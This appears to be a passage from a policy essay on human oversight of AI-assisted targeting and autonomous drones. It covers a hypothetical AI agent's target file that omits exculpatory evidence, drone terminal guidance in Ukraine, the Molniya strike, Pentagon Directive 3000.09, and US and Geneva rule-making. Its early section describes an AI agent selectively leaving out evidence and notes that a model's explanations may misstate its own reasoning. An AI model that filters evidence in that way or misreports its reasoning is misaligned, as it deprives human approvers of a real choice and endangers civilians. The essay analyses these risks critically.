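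Davidovic writes that armies' progress with such agents is unclear, but their plans are public. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another Pentagon office offered a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

A software agent can decide which sensor to use next, how to reconcile conflicting reports, and when to request human help. It may also store earlier cases and accept weaker evidence because of them. These abilities make it useful, but Davidovic argues that they also move initiative and interpretation to the software before anyone sees a choice. She thinks human judgement counts only if it helps to explain why an attack happened. If the agent's selection of evidence largely determines which target people attack, a person's final approval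 does little to explain the attack.

She compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video proving the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. The officer's omission is the main explanation for the wrongful charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

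To test this argument, suppose an officer asks an agent to find the commander of the rocket teams in a district. The agent produces a file on one man, with a confidence score of 91 per cent, and recommends bombing his house that evening.

| In the file | Left out | How the approver could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The man's phone was near two rocket launches | So were 60 other phones, because both sites are beside a market | Ask how many phones were there |
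| He shares a chat group with two known fighters | The group has 140 members and organises water deliveries | Read the messages |
| His voice is on a recent call from the phone | A call made on the day of a launch has a different voice, perhaps his brother's | Listen to the older call, if the agent kept a link to it |
| He will be at home at 21:40 | He drives to work alone at six every morning | Ask for other times and places to attack |
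| Phone signals suggest that the house is almost empty | His three small children have no phones | Watch the house, or ask someone who knows the family |

In 20 seconds, the approver could read only the left-hand column and would probably agree. With an hour and the original data, the approver could discover how weak the evidence from the market and the chat group was. The older call would be harder to find if the agent had discarded it as a bad recording. The approver could easily miss the morning drive, because the file presents only the choice of whether to bomb the house and doesn't prompt a comparison with other plans. The approver could not learn about the children from the phone data.

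Davidovic's argument is therefore convincing when approvers are hurried or can see only the file. It is too strong when an approver can search the evidence and ask for alternatives, because that person's judgement could still change the outcome. Human staff also leave things out, as the navigator did at Kunduz. A commander can ask either a navigator or an AI agent about an omission, but a language model's explanation may not describe what actually caused it.

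The prosecutor analogy also suggests a remedy, because in court a defence lawyer looks for the alibi. An army could ask another analyst, or a separate agent, to build the best case that the man is a civilian. Two agents searching for opposite conclusions are less likely to leave out the same recording, especially if they run on different models, though Davidovic rightly objects that an agent overseeing another must also interpret the evidence.

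Davidovic thinks it is unrealistic to ban such agents from this role. She recommends better testing, fixed safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns that insisting on a person's final approval can distract from these measures.

### What makes approval more than formal

Approval is more likely to involve real judgement if the approver has enough time, independent evidence and freedom to refuse, and if the army keeps a record of rejections. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

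| Condition | What it requires | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence, unless waiting would be dangerous | Weak |
| Independent evidence | Something to check that does not come from the same software | Some, but indirect |
| Record of rejections | A log of who refused which proposals, why, and who was right | None of the four studies tested it |
| Freedom to refuse | No quota, and no penalty for an honest refusal | None of the four studies tested it |

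More time helps little if people have nothing to examine. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, harder rounds made people 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to change their answers. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so this does not show the effect of time alone.

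Independent evidence seems more helpful. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare what they saw with a guide. Assuming participants were initially right as often as during practice, wrong AI advice changed roughly 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the civilians'. Holbrook's volunteers, who had only their memories to rely on, changed 58 to 67 per cent of their answers when the robot disagreed. However, the tasks and participants differed, and some of the changes in Holbrook's experiments corrected wrong answers.

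Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, which reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This may not be enough for targeting, because the participants in Holbrook's own study had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the robot gave its advice.

A record of rejections could show whether analysts are checking the proposals. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and an analyst catches half of them, the analyst should reject about 5 in every 100, and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of approving 100 in a row. A long run of approvals would therefore be a warning sign, although an analyst who wasn't checking could hide it by rejecting a few proposals at random. Supervisors could guard against this by occasionally inserting a proposal they know to be false. The record would also help engineers,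 who otherwise cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one that nobody questioned.

Freedom to refuse is not enough either, since many volunteers in these experiments followed the advice even though they could ignore it without penalty. But approval means very little if the analyst cannot refuse. B. told +972 that superiors shouted at the analysts to bring more targets, and other sources said they had to treat Lavender's decisions almost as orders. An analyst under that pressure might notice the brother's voice and still approve the strike.

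According to The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers worked in the army's target centre early in the war. At an hour per name, they could have checked 37,000 names in about 15 eight-hour shifts each, though they had other targets to vet and would have had to check again where each person was before an attack. The usual objection to careful checking is that it takes too long. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Speed may be essential against a rocket team that is about to fire, but it is rarely so important against a junior militant asleep at home.

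## Drones in Ukraine that complete an attack without a radio link

An analyst in a target centre can withdraw an approval if new information arrives before the strike. A drone pilot in Ukraine may lose that chance seconds after approving an attack if enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use drones that can complete an attack without contact with the pilot, and both are testing drones that also choose their own targets.

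### Why jamming encouraged autonomy

Pilots steer most small attack drones using a live video feed. A jammer floods the drone's frequencies with radio noise, which can cut off the picture, the controls or both. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger transmitters to cover wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a drone that descends behind a hill may lose its signal just before impact.

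In 2024, a Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor said that most units' hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, and to as little as 10 per cent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. One solution is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, and another is to let an onboard computer fly the last stretch. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates both sides' growing interest in the second approach to mid-2023 or earlier.

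### Terminal guidance step by step

Software that steers a drone through its final approach is called terminal guidance. CSIS describes how it works in the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems:

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting software.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area. If the screen shows heavy interference, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.
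3. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and locks the software onto it.
4. The software tracks the target and steers towards it. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts.
5. If the link fails, the drone continues and strikes.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module costing $50 to $100 that uses two algorithms, one to track the target and the other to fly the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target moves.

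The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Jamming had defeated two ordinary drones sent against a suspected Russian drone team in warehouses there. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They compared the building on the screen with a digital map, agreed that it was the target and locked on. The Bumblebee lost its signal as it descended but still hit the building. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

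Lipa and his navigator had chosen the building, so the Bumblebee was working as a semi-autonomous weapon. How long it flew without their control depended on how far from the target it locked on. Early versions of Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could attack from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, that lengthens the final flight from about 14 seconds to 72.

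The pilot can use that time if the radio link holds. In a test of Underdog, the drone repeatedly dived at a moving car, and each time the pilot took back control just before impact. A jammer beside the car might have prevented him from doing so.

### How much the software improves hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. The Bumblebee's advertised hit rate of more than 70 per cent comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026).

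Ukrainian technicians were less positive, telling The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts could be right. A skilled pilot with a clear video feed can aim at the weakest part of a tank, whereas CSIS says the software usually hits the tank somewhere. If the feed cuts out, though, even a skilled pilot will probably miss altogether.

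### What is in regular use

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny share of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. But drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range quadcopters and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

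The Hornet, one of these longer-range drones, can fly more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. It is unclear whether an operator marked each target on a screen. At the Hornet's advertised cruising speed of about 100 kilometres an hour, a 200-kilometre flight takes two hours, so it matters whether anyone looks at the target when the drone arrives.

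Long-range drones have become more autonomous too. In early 2025, the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, still relied mainly on manual control for its final approach. By June 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

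Some units also use software from the American company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones. A person sets the target, and the drones decide among themselves which one attacks first and when. One unit had used it more than 100 times, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*.

### Drones said to find their own targets

There is much less evidence for drones that select targets. The earliest reported killings by such drones in Ukraine date from 2024, when ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report based on the account of the manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The drones had no video feed or other link, so the death count must come from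 some other observation. This was a single test, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." Taken literally, that would include soldiers who were surrendering or badly wounded, and using the drone only in areas without civilians would not protect them.

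Russia's V2U reportedly selects its own targets too, but an attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station there, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that it then chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

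Investigators found no antenna on the Molniya drone, so nobody could have called it back. The strongest evidence that it chose a target is its unencrypted code, in which Ukrainian officials say they could see what kinds of object it was meant to recognise and attack. The missing antenna does not prove that it chose a target, because a drone programmed with coordinates does not need an antenna either. The Nvidia minicomputer on board does not prove it either. A Russian Shahed drone recovered in June 2025 carried the same type of computer, but also had a radio link that let operators steer it from up to 150 kilometres away, according to *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025).

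The strike is a poor test of whether machines can tell civilians from fighters, because people chose the petrol station as the target. Local officials say Russia has been aiming at pumps and propane tanks in these trials. Even a drone that recognised the tanks perfectly would have attacked a place where civilians buy fuel.

It is also unclear whether the Molniya is still being tested. Kramer calls its guidance system experimental. But three days before the strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) relayed a claim by the Ukrainian electronics expert known as Flash that Russia was already using the autonomous version in large numbers. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from them, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

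There is less evidence for other claims. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that a Ukrainian general called another Shahed variant, the MS001, a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target. The Ukrainian company X-Drone has developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person's involvement. Pilots can abort attacks the software selects, but if the radio link failed, the drones could find and attack targets without a pilot. DroneXL notes that nobody has established whether they have done so.

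| Drone | Status | Who selected the target | When a person last saw the target | Could anyone call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopters with terminal guidance | Regular use | Pilot | At lock-on, often about a minute or less before impact | Yes, until the link fails |
| Hornet | Regular use | Unclear | Unclear; up to two hours earlier if only before launch | Unclear |
| Swarmer groups | Regular use in some units | Operator; the drones decide which attacks and when | Unclear | Unclear |
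| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | On trial or in mass use; accounts differ | Operators chose the petrol station, the drone reportedly chose the exact object | Before launch, if at all | No |
| V2U | Reportedly in use | Reportedly the drone | Possibly never | Reportedly not |
| Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters | One test in 2024 | The drones, within an area people chose | Possibly never | No |

### One vehicle from a group

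Some drones are hard to classify because an operator selects a group of targets and the drone selects one target from it. Just Security gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could also identify and prioritise targets with their cameras, and could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

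Suppose an operator marks a row of six bombers, the link fails and the drone dives at the third. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is probably a semi-autonomous attack, because the operator selected a specific target group. Nobody selected the third bomber in particular, but this hardly matters on a military airfield if the operator would have been willing to destroy any of the six.

It matters more if the group can change. Suppose the operator marks three army lorries in a farmyard. After the link fails, one of them leaves and a farmer parks a similar lorry in its place. If the software has kept the original three in view, it can still attack one that the operator selected. If it loses sight of them behind a barn and then searches for "lorries", it may choose the farmer's. In that case, the drone would have changed from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one during the attack,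 without anyone changing a setting.

Just Security argues that the Pentagon should specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. One workable rule would be to count a target as selected only while the software has tracked it without a break. Even a lock on a single vehicle might not always meet that rule. The Underdog test could not show whether the lock would have jumped to another car in traffic, because the target car was alone and in constant view.

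### How quickly a last look becomes outdated

Continuous tracking keeps the drone on the right lorry but does not show who has since walked up to it. Suppose an operator sees that the farmyard contains no civilians, and then the link fails. If civilians enter at random, at an average rate of r an hour, the chance that at least one has entered after t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

With two arrivals an hour, the chance is about 10 per cent after 3 minutes and 63 per cent after 30. The last column below gives the chance for a quarter of the area, assuming a quarter as many arrivals.

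| Time since the last look | Whole area, 2 arrivals an hour | Quarter of the area, 1 arrival every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 1% |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 28% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 22% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 63% |

The formula assumes that people arrive independently and at a steady average rate. But families arrive together, and more people arrive when a shift ends or a market opens. An explosion may empty a street and then fill it with rescue workers.

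The table also gives only the chance that someone has entered. That person may have left since, and the drone may not hit them. If every visitor stayed for exactly ten minutes, the chance of finding at least one there would rise to 28 per cent after ten minutes and stay at that level. But at a petrol station with 20 customers an hour, the chance that someone has arrived reaches 63 per cent in three minutes.

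### Limits on time and area

The same formula can help decide how soon a machine's permissive orders should expire after it loses contact. At two arrivals an hour, the drone must strike within about 92 seconds of the last look to keep the chance of a new arrival below 5 per cent. A 72-second dive from 2,000 metres is within this limit, but a half-hour search is not. On a stretch of front with one arrival a day, the limit would be about 74 minutes.

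Commanders would seldom know the arrival rate this precisely. An estimate from an hour of surveillance could be badly wrong if that hour fell during a curfew. Commanders could still use the highest plausible rate, or watch the area for longer before launch.

Time limits are easier to enforce than limits on area because they require only a clock. To stay inside an area, a drone must know where it is, which is harder if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. Ukrainian long-range drones deal with this by comparing roads, rivers and other features below them with stored satellite images. Snow, smoke or a recently destroyed bridge could make this less reliable.

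Either limit has a military disadvantage. A drone that runs out of time before finding its target has to land, crash or destroy itself, and the army must send another. If the drone lands or crashes without exploding, its warhead is also dangerous to whoever finds it.

### Fewer lost drones and fewer stray hits

There is a strong military case for drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. If 15 per cent of drones succeed, destroying one target takes nearly seven drones on average, and almost six of them fail. If 75 per cent succeed, it takes about 1.3 drones, and one fails for every three targets destroyed. Some failures are harmless, but a jammed drone carrying explosives can fall on a house.

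The software also makes a mistaken choice of target more deadly. Suppose 2 per cent of the vehicles pilots mark are civilian. Of every 1,000 drones launched, 20 would be aimed at civilian vehicles. About 3 would hit them at the lower success rate and 15 at the higher one. An army that needed fewer drones per target could launch fewer, but it might use the spare drones to attack more targets.

Autonomy can protect drone pilots, who have become prime targets. Terminal guidance helps only a little, because a pilot still has to fly the drone most of the way. A drone that needs no pilot removes the danger to pilots, which gives armies a reason to go beyond terminal guidance.

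Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because a shell cannot check what it will hit. This is a good argument for software that checks whether an attack should be stopped. Terminal guidance that only follows the marked target does not do this. Once the radio link fails, a drone with such guidance has better aim than a shell but is similarly unable to check what it will hit.

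### Nobody to respond, and a patrol that can turn back

The main objection to these drones is that nobody can stop the attack if a soldier surrenders or a cyclist rides into view. During a 14-second dive, this differs only modestly from older weapons, because gunners cannot recall a shell either. The problem becomes serious when a drone searches for many minutes, since there is far more time for somebody to surrender or pass by.

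A working radio link lets a pilot decide to spare someone, but it does not guarantee that the pilot will. Human Rights Watch cites city figures showing that drone attacks in Kherson killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024. Russian forces used quadcopters to attack people who were walking, cycling or travelling to work.

Soldiers on a patrol that loses radio contact can still reassess the target before they attack. Suppose they set out to destroy a lorry in a farmyard and arrive half an hour after headquarters last saw it. Their information may be badly out of date, but they can look for themselves. If children are playing beside the lorry, the soldiers can wait, move closer or turn back without asking anyone.

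A target-seeking drone also captures new images when it arrives, but it has only software to interpret them. Designers could program it to break off when it detects a person or a civilian vehicle near the target. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module described by CSIS, already recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry and tanks. If the drone broke off because of a false alarm, only the drone would be lost. However, an enemy could exploit the rule by parking civilian cars beside its guns, and the software might still miss a child hidden behind a vehicle's wheel.

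A patrol that has crossed a minefield may be reluctant to turn back without completing its mission. But if it does turn back, it can tell headquarters about the children, so that nobody attacks the farmyard that evening. A drone without a radio link can't transmit such a warning, so if it breaks off its attack and crashes in a field, headquarters may send another.

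## What rules require of human judgement: the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

A drone that attacks without a radio link can comply with American policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 bans no type of autonomous weapon, and it does not require an operator to look at each target or stay in contact with the weapon. It does require "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is similar to a phrase that governments are considering in Geneva, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both phrases leave open what a person has to know before an attack and whether knowing it at launch is enough.

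### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive does not define an appropriate level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as allowing a commander to meet the requirement before launch, without deciding whether to attack the particular target the weapon finds.

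The directive's loose wording lets one rule cover both a ship under missile attack and a crowded street. However, the directive gives no example of too little human judgement, so a staff officer who objects to a plan has no agreed minimum to cite.

The requirement is also about design, so a weapon can satisfy it by making judgement possible, even if a careless commander exercises none. If a munition's control screen shows the search area and every hospital in it, and the commander launches without looking, the design may still meet the requirement. But the commander has probably broken a separate rule in the Department of Defense directive, which requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

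The limits on time and area are more specific. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended must stop or get more input from the operator. A munition with no radio link cannot receive that input, so it must stop. This resembles a weapons control status that expires, except that the time limit depends on the commander's intent rather than on when contact was lost.

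But the commander's intentions are also the only measure of whether the limits are tight enough. A munition that searches an entire town for 40 minutes meets the requirement if the commander intended it to do so. Only the law of war and the commander's own caution would narrow the limits further.

The directive covers awareness of the weapon as well as the enemy. Controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. That rule addresses the confusion over Patriot's automatic mode that contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. The technology must also be "explainable by relevant personnel", which is much harder to achieve with a neural network than with a radar display.

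### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most of the directive concerns which weapons the Pentagon may build and field. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
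| Human judgement | The design includes what people will need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training let people exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

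Officials conducting these reviews could identify a weapon that performs badly in cities, but they cannot know whether a given block will be empty on the night of an attack, because they finish their work long before anyone plans it.

A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This rule is sensible for a new warhead or theatre of war, but harder to apply to software that engineers retrain every few weeks, because small updates could add up to a substantial change without any one of them triggering a review.

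The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior reviews. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator selects their targets. The second is supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects and not people. The third is supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

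The exemption for defending bases would probably cover a Patriot battery set to stop incoming missiles. The exemption depends on what the battery's users intend to shoot at, but the battery that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003 had misidentified its target. Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary testing and approval, but the senior officials do not have to examine them for the danger of misidentification. The directive does not cover mines.

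In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews, which are the main occasion for senior officials to check that a weapon meets the general requirement for human judgement. The requirement itself is in a different paragraph and still applies.

Congress has therefore given the Pentagon 30 days to notify it of a waiver, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration, under last year's defence policy law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). An earlier law requires annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. Basumallik and colleagues also propose requiring an update when a waiver lasts longer than expected. This would close a loophole, but a munition can still fly many missions in the 30 days before Congress must be notified.

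### An army proposal to judge the whole engagement

The reviews cover the making of a weapon in detail, but the directive gives commanders much less guidance on when to launch one. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, proposes rules to fill this gap. Deveraux thinks the debate is too focused on the seconds after someone switches a weapon on. In his view, people always control a weapon because they design it, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it.

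He organises the rules under four headings:

- **Certification:** the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons would need special training and a formal qualification.
- **Authority:** a commander could launch after a trained and certified staff had planned a lawful attack. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers.
- **Restrictions:** some limits on targets and situations would apply everywhere, and a checklist would make each unit set others for its own mission.
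- **Accountability:** units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps through a database like those used for aviation accidents.

The checklist is probably the most useful part. Under the current directive, a commander could satisfy the rule on time and area by accepting whatever settings the munition offers. A checklist could require the staff to record who last saw the area, how many civilians were there and what would make that information outdated. Investigators would then have evidence of what the commander knew, which was hard to reconstruct after the Kunduz strike.

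Deveraux's claim that people are always in control is less convincing. By the same reasoning, an engineer who lays a mine controls it when a child steps on it ten years later, because the engineer chose the mine and the place. The engineer may well be responsible for the death but could no longer prevent it. Deveraux's account of judgement covers the whole engagement, yet most of the judging happens before launch, so even a careful plan made at noon cannot account for a funeral procession that appears at half past twelve.

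His warning about senior officers is stronger than it first appears, because a general may be more cautious than a captain but usually knows less about the street in question. Referring every decision to senior officers could therefore add authority but reduce awareness of the situation.

### The new directive that has yet to appear

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public one. A law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

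Under the president's order, NSPM-11, the new version of the directive should reflect how fast AI is changing, respect the chain of command and fit the rest of the order, which calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

The memorandum could make the rules stricter, because its definition of controllability, read literally, requires more contact with the weapon than the 2023 directive does. The White House requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost its link. The Pentagon could argue, however, that engineers can still correct the next munition, or that a built-in timer counts as control.

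Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the deadline. In a letter of 12 June, he warned Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into attacking people in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces, a concern that critics of these weapons seldom raise.

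A military that cares only about winning still has good reason to want careful testing. Ordinary tests measure how often a weapon fails by accident, but an enemy looks for the rare scene that makes it fail every time. If software mistakes a certain arrangement of pipes on a lorry for a rocket launcher, the average error rate is a poor guide to the risk once the enemy has found that arrangement. Gallego asked six questions, including whether allies had been briefed and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and wanted answers by 26 June.

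The Pentagon is reorganising to use far more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

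The command's approved mission is to integrate the armed forces with industry, build affordable uncrewed systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than whatever they destroy. The mission statement does not mention human judgement. This omission may mean little, since the statement is a single sentence about purpose, but the command will probably influence training and doctrine, which give vague words such as "appropriate" their practical meaning.

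### Anthropic and the right to refuse a use

The directive's vagueness led to a commercial dispute in early 2026. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

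Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the AI models of the time were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. Anthropic did not argue that such weapons would always be wrong.

The government holds that commanders and elected officials should decide how to use a tool within the law. In June, NSPM-11 turned this position into policy for every supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

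The government has a strong case against a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle, because soldiers might die and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. Its case is weaker against a supplier that refuses in advance to sell a product for a job it thinks the product cannot do. That refusal is like an aircraft manufacturer's warning against flying its planes in icy conditions, which would not amount to taking over commanders' authority.

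Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about the standard a weapon should meet than about who should apply it. The 2023 directive already requires evidence that an autonomous weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If Anthropic was right that its models were not reliable enough, a weapon that used one to choose targets should have failed the senior reviews. The company's refusal would then have mattered mainly if the Pentagon misjudged the evidence or waived the reviews. There is reason to worry about this, because Hegseth's January strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

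### What Congress may add

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put many of its requirements into law. The draft would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and stop an attack. It would also require a fail-safe way to return to manual control and records of how the weapons selected targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

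Many of these clauses follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. The levels are based on danger, and their definitions don't specify what a person must know or do at either one. Almost any weapon with a warhead would be at level 2, whether it targeted submarines or people in a market.

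Another clause in the bill would matter more to a commander. It requires people to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon they deploy, which would normally rule out a munition designed to keep searching for targets after losing its communications link. The bill allows an exception if the secretary finds the unmonitored weapon safer and more reliable for the job than supervised alternatives and notifies Congress, and if no defence committee objects within 30 days. The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgement would still apply.

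This exception rests on a sensible comparison, since an unmonitored drone that recognises tanks well may endanger fewer civilians than a supervised one that often crashes when jammed. But the result depends heavily on where the Pentagon tests the two drones. A test on an empty range would favour the drone with the better aim, while a test in a busy town would also show the value of an operator who can call off an attack.

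The Senate committee assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these weapons, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Stricter requirements achieve little if nobody has the staff to test whether weapons meet them.

The House committee's lighter version would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. It would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could bring in software that proposes targets for a person to approve, as Lavender did in Gaza. The 2023 directive barely covers such software because it applies to weapons, not to the lists from which people choose targets.

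The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, based on the House bill and their committee's version, for Congress to vote on. The clauses described here come from the summer drafts, and Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final wording might differ substantially. They also pointed out that the Senate draft did not address the directive's waiver, which left it unclear whether the waiver would survive.

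### Judgement and control in Geneva

American law would bind only American forces, but wider negotiations are taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose experts Suchman addressed in 2016. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that armed forces can comply with the law of war.

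The phrase is a compromise between American diplomats, who have long preferred "judgement", and the many supporters of a treaty who want "control". "Context-appropriate" lets the balance vary with the situation. A torpedo in the deep ocean might need little control after launch, while a drone above a market might need an operator who can see what its sensors show.

The wording also implies that commanders must be aware of the situation, because nobody can decide how much control a context requires without knowing the context. A commander would have to find out whether civilians are present, how quickly that could change and what harmless objects might resemble the target. The American phrase "appropriate levels" of judgement could be read as requiring the same knowledge, but the link is less direct.

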